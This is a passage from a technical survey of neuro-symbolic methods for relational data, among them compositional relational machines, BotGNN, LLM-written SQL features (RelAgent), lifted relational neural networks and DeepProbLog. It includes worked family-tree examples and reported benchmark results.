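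### Hidden units with definitions

A DRM stops being readable at its inner layers. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with compositional relational machines (CRMs), in which every hidden unit has its own relational feature. The inputs are simple features, and two operations build all the others. One joins two features with "and", and the other requires two variables to stand for the same thing.

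Ann and Ben, the parents from the earlier example, show why both are necessary:

```
M(X)     if parent(X, U) and musician(U)
L(X)     if parent(X, V) and lefthanded(V)
ML(X)    if parent(X, U) and musician(U) and parent(X, V) and lefthanded(V)
SAME(X)  if the body of ML holds and U = V
```

M, L and ML hold for both parents. Only Ann satisfies SAME, because only she has a left-handed child who is also a musician. The paper proves that these two operations can build an equivalent of every feature that the mode declarations allow, if all the simple features are available. The full set is too large, so the researchers sample combinations up to a fixed depth.

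A hidden unit i then computes

```
output_i = f_i · g( Σ_j w_ji · output_j )
```

where f_i is 1 if the unit's feature holds for the example and 0 otherwise, g is an activation function such as ReLU, and the sum runs over the units that feed into it. The factor f_i works as a gate. For Ben, the SAME unit outputs 0 whatever weights training has found. This is a stronger guarantee than a label attached after training, because the unit cannot be active unless the condition in its definition holds. The amount it contributes still depends on the weights.

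To explain a prediction, the method takes the final unit with the largest output and prints its feature and the simpler features that feature was built from. Srinivasan and colleagues tested these explanations on two artificial problems with known answers. In the first, a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car. The CRM classified every test train correctly, and every explanation passed. The second task was to recognise illegal chess positions with two kings and a rook. The CRM's accuracy was again perfect to the reported precision, and 90% of its explanations passed.

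The overall score of 90% for chess overstates how well the explanations did on illegal positions. An explanation for a negative example passes if it contains none of the correct reasons for a positive one. Every feature in an explanation must be true of the example, so the explanation passes automatically if none of those reasons applies. For instance, a westbound train has no short, closed car, so its explanation cannot include one. Nearly all legal chess positions also pass automatically, and they make up about two-thirds of the data. The 90% score therefore means that explanations failed for roughly three in ten illegal positions. Among these failures, the researchers found 19 kinds of faulty explanation, some close to the correct one and others wrong. Accuracy did not reveal these faults because the classifications were correct.

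They also trained CRMs to imitate a GNN on ten collections of cancer-drug tests, each with about 3,000 compounds. The CRM's prediction matched the GNN's 81% of the time on average, against 66% for always guessing the more common class. In one collection, the GNN gave essentially every compound the same class, yet the CRM's prediction still differed 10% of the time. The system shows an explanation only when the two predictions match. Even then, the explanation describes how the CRM reached the answer, and the GNN may have reached it differently.

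A CRM can avoid that problem by making the predictions itself, though less accurately. Averaged over the ten collections, a vote among three CRMs was right 65% of the time, while the GNN and a DRM with 500 features both reached 70%. Always predicting the majority class would be right 58% of the time. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and the CRMs used simpler features than the DRM.

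### Giving a graph network the whole clause

Drawing features from the most specific clause discards most of it. BotGNN, the method that Dash and colleagues introduced in 2021, passes the entire clause to a GNN. It creates one node for each condition and one for each thing, then connects every condition to the things it mentions. The depth-2 clause for Abe and Bart gives this path, among others:

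```
abe → [parent(abe, homer)] → homer → [parent(homer, bart)] → bart
```

For a molecule, the graph contains nodes for rings and functional groups as well as atoms and bonds. This gives a GNN information it could not compute from the bonds alone. For example, an ordinary GNN cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a six-node ring, but it can if background definitions have already labelled the rings by size.

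Dash and colleagues tested five kinds of GNN on more than 70 real-world datasets, with background knowledge that included hundreds of relations. BotGNNs were significantly more accurate than both GNNs without this knowledge and an earlier, simpler method of adding it. They also compared favourably with ordinary networks given true-or-false features. This advantage may be small, since the GNN with background knowledge and the DRM performed equally well in the 2022 cancer-drug comparison.

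The conversion loses some information. The arrows record which person is the parent and which is the child, but the GNNs in these experiments treat the graph as undirected. The node for `parent(abe, homer)` then has Abe and Homer as neighbours, but the connections do not show which of them is the parent. An explanation that depends on who is whose parent would need checking against the network, even though the original clause was clear. BotGNN also has no list of readable features where the network makes its decision, and it provides no explanations of its own.

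### A language model that writes the features

All these systems depend on someone to write the mode declarations and background definitions. RelAgent, from Huang, Tichelman and colleagues (2026), in *RELAGENT*, gives the job of finding features to a language model, which writes them in SQL, the standard database query language. With a table `parent` that has the columns `parent` and `child`, a query for the number of grandchildren looks like this:

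```
SELECT a.parent, COUNT(*) AS grandchildren
FROM parent a JOIN parent b ON b.parent = a.child
GROUP BY a.parent
```

It returns Abe with a count of 2. The join condition does the same work as the shared variable U in the grandparent rule.

The language model, GPT-5.2 from 2025, first explores the database. It then submits a set of queries and chooses a tree-based model, such as XGBoost or CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The system trains that model and returns its score on validation data. The language model can inspect past trials, look for examples that were predicted incorrectly, and revise the queries. After five independent searches of up to 60 turns each, the system keeps the program with the best validation score. That program makes predictions without a language model.

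Huang and colleagues compared RelAgent with many alternatives, including KumoRFM-2, the commercial pretrained model mentioned earlier. These are the average AUROC scores for classification:

| Method | RelBench v1 (12 tasks) | RelBench v2 (4 tasks) | 4DBInfer (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelAgent | 78.38 | 87.32 | 81.38 |
| KumoRFM-2 | 79.60 | 85.91 | 79.96 |
| KumoRFM-1 | 76.71 | 81.04 | 79.17 |
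| GraphSAGE (a GNN) | 75.83 | 83.99 | 79.40 |

KumoRFM-2 leads on RelBench v1 and RelAgent on the other two. Their scores are not fully comparable, because RelAgent trains a predictor for each task while KumoRFM-2 works without task-specific training. The gap on RelBench v1 is 1.22 points, about as much as RelAgent's average varied with the search limit. The average was 77.81, 77.48, 78.87 and 78.38 with limits of 10, 20, 30 and 60 turns. A model with readable inputs can evidently compete with the best opaque ones, including the Relational Transformer, which scored 70.65 here without task-specific training.

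The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time and measured the average on RelBench v1 again:

| Version of RelAgent | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.38 |
| No access to stored results of past trials | 75.78 |
| Anonymised table and column names | 74.44 |
| Written rules in place of a learned predictor | 69.92 |
| No validation loop | 66.86 |

The validation loop matters most. Without it, the language model has to submit a program it has never tested, and the result is worse than the 75.62 that LightGBM scores with features designed by people. Descriptive names also help, because the language model can infer a useful feature from "last comment date" more easily than from "column 7". But the anonymised version also hid the dataset names, and RelBench has been public since 2024, so part of the drop after anonymisation may reflect what the language model remembered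 about the benchmark.

The features themselves contribute to RelAgent's performance. With TabPFN-2.5 as the predictor in every case, RelAgent's features scored 78.13, compared with 74.92 for human-designed features and 75.55 for a standard automatic method. In tests on three tasks, time-based features, such as activity in the last 30 days, were the most valuable.

The search can still return a feature that is only nearly right. In one experiment, the task was to find nodes that belong to a triangle in graphs where every node also had an edge to itself. Only one of three runs produced a feature that excluded those self-edges. Another used a count named `cycle3_cnt`, which also counted following a node's self-edge three times. Anyone who read the query carefully could find the mistake, but a user who saw only the name would probably assume that it counted triangles.

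### What readable features explain

Huang and colleagues call RelAgent's predictions intrinsically interpretable because each one can be traced to readable queries and their values. Part of this claim is certainly true. Two customers with the same values for every feature must get the same prediction, so an explanation that refers to anything outside the features is false. If no query uses a customer's age or anything derived from it, age cannot have affected the result. This guarantee is useful to an auditor, and it is not available with a network that has free access to the whole database.

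However, the features do not determine how the predictor combines them. The paper follows one search in detail, where the task is to predict whether a Stack Exchange user will post, vote or comment in the next three months. When the language model switched from one kind of tree model to another but kept the same four queries, the best validation AUROC rose from about 78.8 to about 89.9. The two models must have ranked many users differently, but a person who read only the queries would have the same explanation for both.

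The program selected for this task has seven queries and 500 trees, each up to six levels deep, so it can have up to 32,000 leaves. The researchers summarise it with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, and find that recent activity matters most on average. This summary is informative but, unlike a rule, it doesn't give the conditions under which a particular user would have received a different prediction.

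One remedy is to make the combination readable as well. The version of RelAgent with written rules does this, and its average score of 69.92 suggests a large loss in performance. But the loss varies widely between tasks. The rules scored 88.91 on Stack Exchange activity, against 90.41 for the full system, and 83.45 against 85.23 on predicting whether a racing driver will qualify in the top three. On clinical-trial outcomes, they scored only 55.55 against 71.86. In the first two cases, most users would probably accept the loss for a model they could read from start to finish.

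Even the large losses may overstate how much readability reduces performance, because the language model wrote those rules and no training procedure fitted them to the data. The experiment therefore compares written rules with learned trees, and does not test how well a short set of learned rules would do with the same features.

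## Rules as templates for building networks

Deep relational machines and RelAgent compute logical features and then train a predictor on them. A lifted relational neural network (LRNN) instead uses the rules to build the network itself. The designer writes a template, which is a set of rules with variables. Grounding the template on an example produces a network for that example. A larger family produces a larger network, but all the networks share the same weights because the weights belong to the rules. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. Gustav Šourek, who now publishes as Gustav Šír, still develops it as the software framework NeuraLogic.

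### The grandparent rule as a network

Every rule and every fact in an LRNN has a number attached:

```
w :: grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
1 :: parent(abe, homer)
1 :: parent(homer, bart)
1 :: parent(homer, lisa)
```

Of the rule's 64 ground instances in this family, the system keeps only the two active ones, whose bodies hold. It then creates four kinds of node:

- a fact node for each recorded fact, which outputs the fact's number;
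- an atom node for each recorded or derived fact, which combines everything that supports it;
- a rule node for each active instance, which combines the conditions in its body;
- an aggregation node for each rule and each fact it derives, which combines the instances that lead to that fact.

Leaving aside the `person` facts, the result is a network of twelve nodes. Designers can choose the functions that these nodes compute. Šourek, Svatoš and colleagues (2017), in *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, use the following ones, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

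```
rule node    = s( 6 · (sum of its k inputs − k + 0.5) )
aggregation  = w · (average of its rule nodes)
atom node    = s( 6 · (sum of its inputs − 0.5) )
```

A rule node works roughly like "and", since its output is high only if all its inputs are high. An atom node works roughly like "or". With w = 1, the calculation for Abe and Bart runs as follows:

| Node | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
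| Atom `parent(abe, homer)` | s(6 × (1 − 0.5)) | 0.953 |
| Atom `parent(homer, bart)` | s(6 × (1 − 0.5)) | 0.953 |
| Rule instance with U = Homer | s(6 × (0.953 + 0.953 − 1.5)) | 0.919 |
| Aggregation | 1 × 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Atom `grandparent(abe, bart)` | s(6 × (0.919 − 0.5)) | 0.925 |

The output is a degree of truth, as in fuzzy logic, rather than a probability like those that other systems attach to rules. Facts can also have degrees of truth. If `parent(homer, bart)` has the value 0.6 because the birth record is smudged, the final output falls to 0.70.

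Abe and Homer get no `grandparent` score, whatever the value of w, because no active instance leads to that fact and so the network has no node for it. The same is true of Abe and Mia in the two-family database, where a graph neural network that scores pairs of node vectors cannot distinguish Mia from Bart.

Training adjusts w by gradient descent. Suppose w starts at 0.5, so that Bart and Lisa both score 0.440, and the target for each is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, each contributes −0.761 to the gradient. Because they share w, these contributions add up to a gradient of −1.523. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.652 and both scores to 0.645. A third grandchild or a different family would also use the new weight.

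### Graph neural networks as templates

In the current version of the language, each condition can have its own weight, and the weights can be matrices that multiply vectors. Šír writes a GNN layer as two rules, which for the family database become:

```
new(V) if B · old(U) and parent(V, U)
new(V) if A · old(V)
```

The first rule has an active instance for every child U of V. If the aggregation node sums the instances and the atom node applies ReLU, the result is the layer from the introduction without its constant b. *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka, 2020) shows that several published GNNs differ mainly in how they aggregate and combine these values. A graph convolutional network, a popular design from 2016, needs only one rule because it treats every node as its own neighbour and uses the same matrix for the node and its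 other neighbours.

A template isn't restricted to rules about a node and its neighbours. This one finds rings of six atoms:

```
ring(A, B, C, D, E, F) if bond(A, B) and bond(B, C) and bond(C, D)
    and bond(D, E) and bond(E, F) and bond(F, A)
```

Further rules can compute a vector for each ring from its six atoms and pass it back to them, so that the ring takes part in message passing. This goes beyond the two-variable limit on ordinary GNNs. The rule that defines a ring must require all six atoms to be different, because otherwise going round a triangle twice would satisfy it.

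### The 2015 experiments on molecules

In 2015 Šourek and colleagues tested LRNNs on 78 collections of organic molecules. One contained 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, four concerned toxicity to rats and mice, and 73 recorded whether several thousand compounds each inhibited the growth of a type of tumour. The template contained no chemical expertise. It defined three groups of atom types and three groups of bond types, then described chains of three atoms in terms of these groups:

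```
w1 :: group1(X) if carbon(X)
w2 :: group1(X) if oxygen(X)
w3 :: group1(X) if bromine(X)      ... and so on for every element
```

Before training, `group1` has no particular meaning. Training sets the weights, so the group becomes a soft cluster of elements that are useful for the task. None of the template's rules would make useful predictions if used as an ordinary logical rule.

LRNNs had lower error on a clear majority of the 78 collections than kFOIL and nFOIL, two systems that combine rule learning with a standard statistical classifier. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the two systems date from 2006 and 2007 and the comparison included no graph neural network (GNN). The developers have since used the same language to write GNNs, and by 2020 they were comparing its speed and accuracy with those of specialised GNN software.

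The experiments also gave early evidence of what such a network learns. On the mutation data, one group gave almost the same weight to every element, so it worked as a wildcard. Using a template for longer chains, the researchers looked for the atom chains that produced the highest outputs. These included carbon–chlorine, carbon–bromine and carbon–carbon–fluorine, and the researchers judged at least some of them relevant to mutation.

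### Learning the template

A hand-written template is convenient when experts know the domain, but often they don't know which rules to write. In 2017 Šourek and colleagues automated the job with stacked structure learning, which alternates between adding rules and training weights:

1. Create soft groups of the recorded properties, as in the molecule template.
2. Search for a rule that reduces the error most, retraining only the weights of the rules that predict the target.
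3. Add that rule, and use its body to define new, unnamed predicates for later rules.
4. Retrain all the weights in use and return to step 2.

For the family, the method might invent a predicate with two rules:

```
w1 :: p(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)
w2 :: p(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
```

The rules alone don't show what p means, because its meaning depends on the weights. If both weights are high, p means "parent or grandparent", and if w1 is near zero, it means "grandparent".

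On 72 of the tumour collections, the learned templates were more accurate than kFOIL and nFOIL and slightly less accurate than the largest hand-written template. They were often more compact, although many had several layers of invented predicates.

A cheaper approach is to generate rules from random walks over the relations. Kaur, Kunapuli and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks for Relational Data*, treat the database schema as a graph whose nodes are types of thing, such as person or film, and whose edges are predicates. A walk from person to film through `actedin`, then back to person through the reverse of `directed`, gives this rule:

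```
workedunder(P, Q) if actedin(P, M) and directed(Q, M)
```

For Leo and Marty, the rule has two active instances, one through *The Departed* and one through *The Aviator*, and the network averages them. A walk of two steps along `parent` would likewise give the grandparent rule. But walks produce only chains, so they cannot add a side condition such as "and U also has a sister".

Kaur and colleagues compared several versions on five datasets. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

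| Method | UW-CSE | IMDb | Cora | Mutagenesis | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk network with random walks | 95.9 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 78.0 |
| Walk network with ILP rules | 70.0 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 53.2 | 65.7 |
| LRNN with the same ILP rules | 92.3 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 74.1 |
| Ordinary network with flat features | 86.8 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 94.5 | 54.3 |

The choice of rules seems to matter more than the choice between the two relational networks. The ILP system supplied 3 to 11 rules per dataset, while the walks supplied 80 to 2,500 and did far better on three datasets. Kaur and colleagues suggest that LRNN failed on Cora because it had only four rules, but their own network scored 96.8 with the same four. LRNN scored exactly 50.0 on mutagenesis in every test run, which looks more like a failure of training than a limit of the design. A single walk is easy to read, but a prediction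 that combines 2,500 of them is about as hard to follow as the flat-feature networks in the previous section.

### Neuro-Relational Programs

Soeteman, ten Cate and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Relational Programs*, published in June, give this style of model a precise mathematical definition. Every fact in a Neuro-Relational Program (NRP) can carry a vector, and three types of rule produce new facts with new vectors:

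- a conjunction rule joins facts: it finds every way to satisfy its body, multiplies the vectors involved element by element, and adds up the results that lead to the same new fact;
- a disjunction rule merges different derivations of the same fact by adding their vectors;
- a transformation rule passes the vector of each fact through a function, usually a small neural network.

Suppose `person(homer)` carries the vector (0.7, 2) and the `parent` facts carry none. A short program could then be:

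```
link(X, Y)      joins       parent(X, U), parent(U, Y), person(U)
score(X, Y)     transforms  link(X, Y)
relative(X, Y)  merges      score(X, Y), parentscore(X, Y)
```

The program derives `link(abe, bart)` with the vector (0.7, 2), which comes from Homer. If two people linked Abe to Bart, the program would add their vectors. The neural network in the second rule can then use anything that Homer's vector encodes. (`parentscore` stands for a similar score for parents.)

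The recorded facts alone determine which facts the program derives. The vectors have no effect on this, so, as with LRNNs, no training can make the program derive `link(abe, mia)`. A test on the final vector, such as whether all its numbers are positive, turns the result into a yes or no.

Soeteman and colleagues prove exactly what several versions of the language can compute. In a monadic program, every derived fact and every fact that carries a vector concerns either a single thing or the whole database. These programs can compute the same functions as deep homomorphism networks, a 2024 extension of GNNs that adds up messages over whole patterns, such as triangles, as well as over single edges. They can compute everything an ordinary GNN can and more. For example, a monadic program can multiply the numbers attached to the three nodes in each triangle, then give each node the sum of these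 products over the triangles that contain it.

`grandparent(X, Y)` describes a pair, so it needs a larger part of the language. "Frontier-guarded" programs can derive facts about pairs if the variables in a rule's head appear together in at least one of its conditions. The grandparent rule fails this requirement too, because `parent(X, U)` contains only X and `parent(U, Y)` contains only Y. A designer can satisfy it by adding the condition `candidate(X, Y)`, where `candidate` is a table of the pairs to classify.

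The full language has no such restriction. On databases that list their objects in a fixed order and have no vectors in the input, it can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions in the class uniform TC⁰. A parallel machine can settle these questions in a constant number of steps, however large the database, using a reasonable number of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. If the input facts carry numbers, the language cannot answer some questions in the class, such as whether a fact's number is an even integer. The theorems establish which programs exist, but not whether training will find them.

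A month before the theory came out, Lubarsky, Light and colleagues (2026) described a working system, RelaNN, in *Incorporating Deep Learning Design in Database Queries*. RelaNN translates such programs into ordinary database operations and neural-network code. Its joins place vectors end to end instead of multiplying them. Attention takes two rules. The first scores each pair of a patient and a treatment, and the second adds up the treatments' vectors for each patient, weighted by those scores. RelaNN matched the accuracy of standard implementations of several graph models and took roughly as long to run, but on deep homomorphism networks it was up to 14 times faster.

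NRPs forbid recursion, and so did the original LRNNs. The usual definition of an ancestor is therefore not allowed:

```
ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)
ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and ancestor(U, Y)
```

Without recursion, a designer can write separate rules for grandparents, great-grandparents and so on, but only up to a depth fixed in advance. In the 2015 design, the ban on recursion ensured that a weight appeared at most once on any path through the network, which kept training simple. In NRPs, a recursive rule could go round a loop in the data forever, adding to a vector each time. Some later LRNN templates contain recursion. Šír writes a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, as a rule with the same predicate in its head and its body. This works because a sequence, like a correct family tree, has no loops.

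### The cost of grounding

Suppose a database contains n things and a rule has v variables. Each variable can stand for any of the n things, so the rule has

```
n × n × ... × n  (v times)  =  n^v
```

ground instances. With 10,000 people, the three-variable grandparent rule has 10,000³ = 10¹², a trillion. A computer that checked a million instances a second would need more than eleven days to go through them once.

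Recorded facts make most of this work unnecessary. To find the active instances, a database starts with the facts `parent(X, U)` and looks up only the facts that begin with the same U. If nobody has more than d recorded children, there are at most n choices for X, d for U and d for Y. More generally, a chain with v variables has at most

```
n × d^(v−1)
```

active instances. For 10,000 people with up to three children each, this is 90,000 instead of a trillion. Database software has performed such joins efficiently for decades, and Šír describes evaluating a template rule in the same terms: join the tables, group the rows by the variables in the head, and aggregate each group.

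The saving disappears when one thing has very many links. If all 10,000 people live in one country, the rule "compatriot(X, Y) if lives(X, C) and lives(Y, C)" has 100 million active instances. The saving also disappears when the template treats unrecorded facts as slightly true. Šourek and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as "soft matching", so that a rule about four mutual friends could still apply if two of them were not recorded as friends. The template includes a weak rule that makes any two people friends to some degree. Every group of four people then becomes an active instance of the four-friends rule, which gives 10¹⁶ instances for 10,000 people, counting each ordering separately.

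One remedy is to ground only a sample. Kaur and colleagues found that exhaustive grounding required too much computation with so many walks, so on four of their datasets they sampled 100 or 1,000 instances per walk for each example. A prediction then depends partly on which instances are in the sample, as does any explanation that lists them. Another remedy is to avoid repeating identical computations, which saves work without losing information. Bart and Lisa have the same parent and no recorded children, so a GNN that isn't given names or other features computes identical vectors for them. Šír's software can calculate such vectors once and reuse the result.

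### What the template explains

A template reliably shows which facts could have influenced a prediction. If the only rule for `grandparent` is the one above, deleting `parent(homer, bart)` removes the score for Abe and Bart altogether, so an explanation can truthfully name Homer as the link.

The numbers can still make the network behave differently from the rule. Suppose the template contains

```
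hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
```

and the system makes a prediction when the output is at least 0.9. With Bart as the only recorded grandchild, Abe scores 0.925. Now add `parent(homer, lisa)` with a value of 0.6. The average over the two instances is lower, Abe's score falls to 0.84, and the system withdraws a prediction that the rule still derives. Taking the maximum over instances, which the 2015 design also offered, would avoid this. A reader needs to know the aggregation function as well as the rule.

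With vectors, the gap becomes much wider. Suppose the two-rule GNN template is applied twice, with every starting value at 1. If A = 0 and B = 1, the network counts grandchildren, and a threshold of 1 selects only Abe. If A = 1 and B = 0, everyone keeps the value 1, and the same threshold selects all four people. Both networks have the same template and the same connections for this family, but the `parent` facts don't affect the second network's result. "Abe has a child who has a child" therefore explains why the first network selects Abe, but not why the second does. An auditor can see from the template which connections to examine, but what passes along them depends on the learned matrices.

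A recent application in education shows the same division. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used NeuraLogic to predict whether pupils would answer their next maths question correctly, based on 21,471 recorded answers from Estonian sixth-graders. Their template combines a recurrent network with rules that treat repeated correct answers as a sign of mastery and repeated wrong answers as a sign of a lack of mastery. The combined model predicted more accurately than the same network without the rules.

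Hooshyar and colleagues call the model intrinsically interpretable because its computation graph is explicit. This is largely justified for the rules, since anyone can inspect each rule's weight and how strongly it was active. But much of the information about a pupil passes through the recurrent network's vectors, so the researchers explain individual predictions by estimating the importance of each past answer from gradients. These measure how much a small change in an input would change the output. The same calculation works on an ordinary neural network, so the estimates need the same tests of faithfulness as any other post-hoc explanation. The researchers did not compare them with explanations of the purely neural model.

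## Neural networks inside probabilistic logic programs

In a lifted relational neural network, the effect of adding a fact depends on the functions the designer chose for the nodes. A probabilistic logic program leaves the designer fewer choices, because uncertain facts have probabilities and the laws of probability fix how these combine. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog (2018), a language in which neural networks supply some of the probabilities. The logic program finds the proofs of a query, and training adjusts the networks until the program's answers fit the labels.

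### Possible worlds

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a 2007 language that lets a fact have a probability. Suppose the family's birth records are smudged:

```
0.9 :: parent(abe, homer)
0.8 :: parent(homer, bart)
0.7 :: parent(homer, lisa)
hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
```

ProbLog treats the three facts as independent. Each way of making them true or false is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the individual probabilities. The probability of a query is the total for the worlds in which the rules derive it. Three of the eight worlds give Abe a grandchild:

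| True facts | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| Homer's and Bart's | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 |
| Homer's and Lisa's | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Total | 0.846 |

This calculation is called weighted model counting. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to its variables that satisfies the formula. Here, each model is weighted by its probability.

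Working with proofs alone would be quicker but gives the wrong answer. The proof through Bart has probability 0.72 and the one through Lisa 0.63. Adding them gives an impossible probability of 1.35, because the sum counts the first world, where both proofs succeed, twice. Treating them as independent gives 0.896, which is also wrong because both depend on the same record about Homer.

Lisa's uncertain record raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.846. Adding an uncertain fact to a ProbLog program without negation cannot lower the probability of a query. A lifted relational neural network that averages over rule instances lacks this property.

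The independence assumption still allows a designer to model related readings. If two records come from the same damaged page, the designer can add an uncertain fact about the page and make both readings depend on it.

### Adding two handwritten digits

In DeepProbLog, a neural predicate takes its probabilities from a network. The standard demonstration uses pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a well-known collection of images. The training labels give only the sum of each pair, never the digits themselves. The program needs one rule:

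```
addition(A, B, Z) if digit(A, M) and digit(B, N) and Z = M + N
```

Here `digit` is the neural predicate. To keep the example small, suppose the only digits are 0 and 1, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Image | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For a pair with the label 1, the program finds two proofs: A is 0 and B is 1, or A is 1 and B is 0. An image cannot be both digits, so the proofs exclude each other and the program can add their probabilities:

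```
P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62
```

The goal of training is to raise this probability, P = 0.62. The derivative of P with respect to the probability that A is 0 is 0.7, the probability of the reading of B that completes that proof. With respect to the probability that A is 1, it is 0.3. The usual loss is −log P, so its derivatives are these values divided by −0.62, or about −1.13 and −0.48.

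Training would therefore raise both probabilities if it could, but they must sum to 1. The network's last step, softmax, enforces this by converting raw scores into probabilities. The gradient for A's raw scores is −0.103 for 0 and +0.103 for 1, so a training step makes 0 more likely and 1 less likely. Ordinary backpropagation then computes the gradients for the network's weights. The network never receives a label for A, so the preference for 0 comes from the rule and the reading of B together.

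Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this program with a convolutional network that predicted the sum directly from both images:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The network alone has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network has to recognise only ten digits. With 300 pairs, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The digit reader also scored 93.4% on sums of two-digit numbers without further training, while a network trained directly on 15,000 such sums scored 60.9%.

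The program can also learn probabilities for its own facts. When 80% of the labels were replaced with random sums, a program that allowed for random labels estimated their proportion at 0.803 and still got 73% of clean test sums right. The network alone got 9% right.

Neural networks have long read these digits easily. Researchers still use the task because it tests learning from indirect labels, and because they can make the logical part as hard as they like by using longer numbers. But a network can get the sums right while misreading the digits, if it learns wrong meanings that fit the labels.

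### Why exact counting is hard

With n uncertain facts there are 2^n possible worlds, which is about 10^30 for 100 facts. There is often a faster method than listing them all, but probably not for every program. If every fact has probability 1/2, all worlds are equally likely, so multiplying the probability of a query by 2^n gives the number of worlds in which it holds. A method that computes exact probabilities for every program can therefore count the solutions of any logical formula.

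That counting problem is the standard hard problem of the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), so exact inference is #P-hard. Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, because the count also answers that question. No known algorithm solves either problem quickly in every case.

DeepProbLog tries to avoid most of the work by compiling the formula. The query about Abe can take this form:

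```
P = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.846
```

In words, Abe is Homer's parent, and either Bart is Homer's child, or Bart is not and Lisa is. The probabilities of the two alternatives can be added because the alternatives exclude each other, and the remaining probabilities can be multiplied because the parts involved have no facts in common. The program first collects the ground rules relevant to the query and turns them into a logical formula. It then rearranges the formula until "or" can become addition and "and" can become multiplication, which produces an arithmetic circuit.

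A circuit works with any input probabilities, so the program can compile it once and reuse it throughout training. The single-digit sums needed only 19 circuits, one for each possible total. For that task, Manhaeve and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds to ground and compile an example and 0.002 seconds to run the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, the largest program they tested, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The circuit also supplies the gradients.

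Running a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In digit addition, for example, as many as 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers have the same sum, and for fifteen-digit numbers there can be 10^15 pairs. A program that enumerates the pairs soon becomes unusable, but one that adds column by column only has to keep track of whether it carries a 1.

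The software library in *KLay* (2024) speeds up existing circuits. It reorganises a circuit so that a graphics processor can evaluate many nodes at once, and it computes gradients the same way. In their 2026 workshop paper, Marra and colleagues note that this can greatly reduce running time but does not remove the computation needed to build a large circuit.

### Training from corrected guesses

Exact counting isn't always necessary during training, but approximate methods can be awkward to differentiate. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, avoid the problem by using the logic to correct the network's guesses. In the digit example, the proof with A as 0 contributes 0.56 of the total 0.62. Once the label is known, the probability that A is 0 is therefore

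```
0.56 / 0.62 = 0.903
```

The network predicted 0.8, and EM-NeSy trains it towards 0.903. The difference of 0.103 equals the size of the gradient found above. The paper proves that with exact inference, the method always gives the network the same gradient as DeepProbLog does. But the logical part now only has to estimate the corrected probabilities, so any inference program will work, including one based on random sampling.

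On sums of two 100-digit numbers, the new method trained in 8.5 minutes, compared with 36.3 minutes for ordinary training with the same exact inference. Peak memory fell from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes. Accuracy was 9.2% and 11.6% respectively, with large variation between runs.

A version that approximates inference by sampling was quick on 9 × 9 Sudoku grids, taking 8.2 minutes, but it judged only 53.3% of them correctly as valid or invalid. On the largest path-finding maps, its accuracy averaged 69.6%, against 93.4% for an earlier method that needs a dedicated solver. These three benchmarks test perception combined with reasoning, and none uses a relational database.

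### Scoring the steps of a proof

Another way to avoid weighted model counting is to change what the probabilities mean. In a stochastic logic program, they describe choices made during a search for a proof. *DeepStochLog* (2021) added neural networks to this kind of program. It compares stochastic logic programs to random walks, and programs that use weighted model counting to random graphs.

Suppose Abe has a second son, Herb, who has no children, and that all the records are certain. A prover looking for Abe's grandchild first picks Homer with probability 0.9 or Herb with 0.1. From Homer it picks Bart with probability 0.6 or Lisa with 0.4. The probability of success is

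```
0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.9
```

The prover can follow only one path at a time, so the two successful paths never overlap and the program can add their probabilities. The sum, 0.9, is the probability that this prover will find a grandchild of Abe, even though Abe certainly has one. Adding Herb lowers it from 1 to 0.9, although Bart and Lisa are still Abe's grandchildren. *DeepStochLog* reports speeds several orders of magnitude faster than systems based on possible worlds.

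DeepStochLog requires a fixed list of outcomes for each network, which suits recognising one of ten digits better than choosing among the children in a family, whose number varies. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its network turns the whole list of conditions still to be proved into a vector, does the same for every list that one more step could produce, and scores each possible next list against the current one. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the possible steps. In training, completing a proof earns a reward of +1 if the query is true and −1 if it is false.

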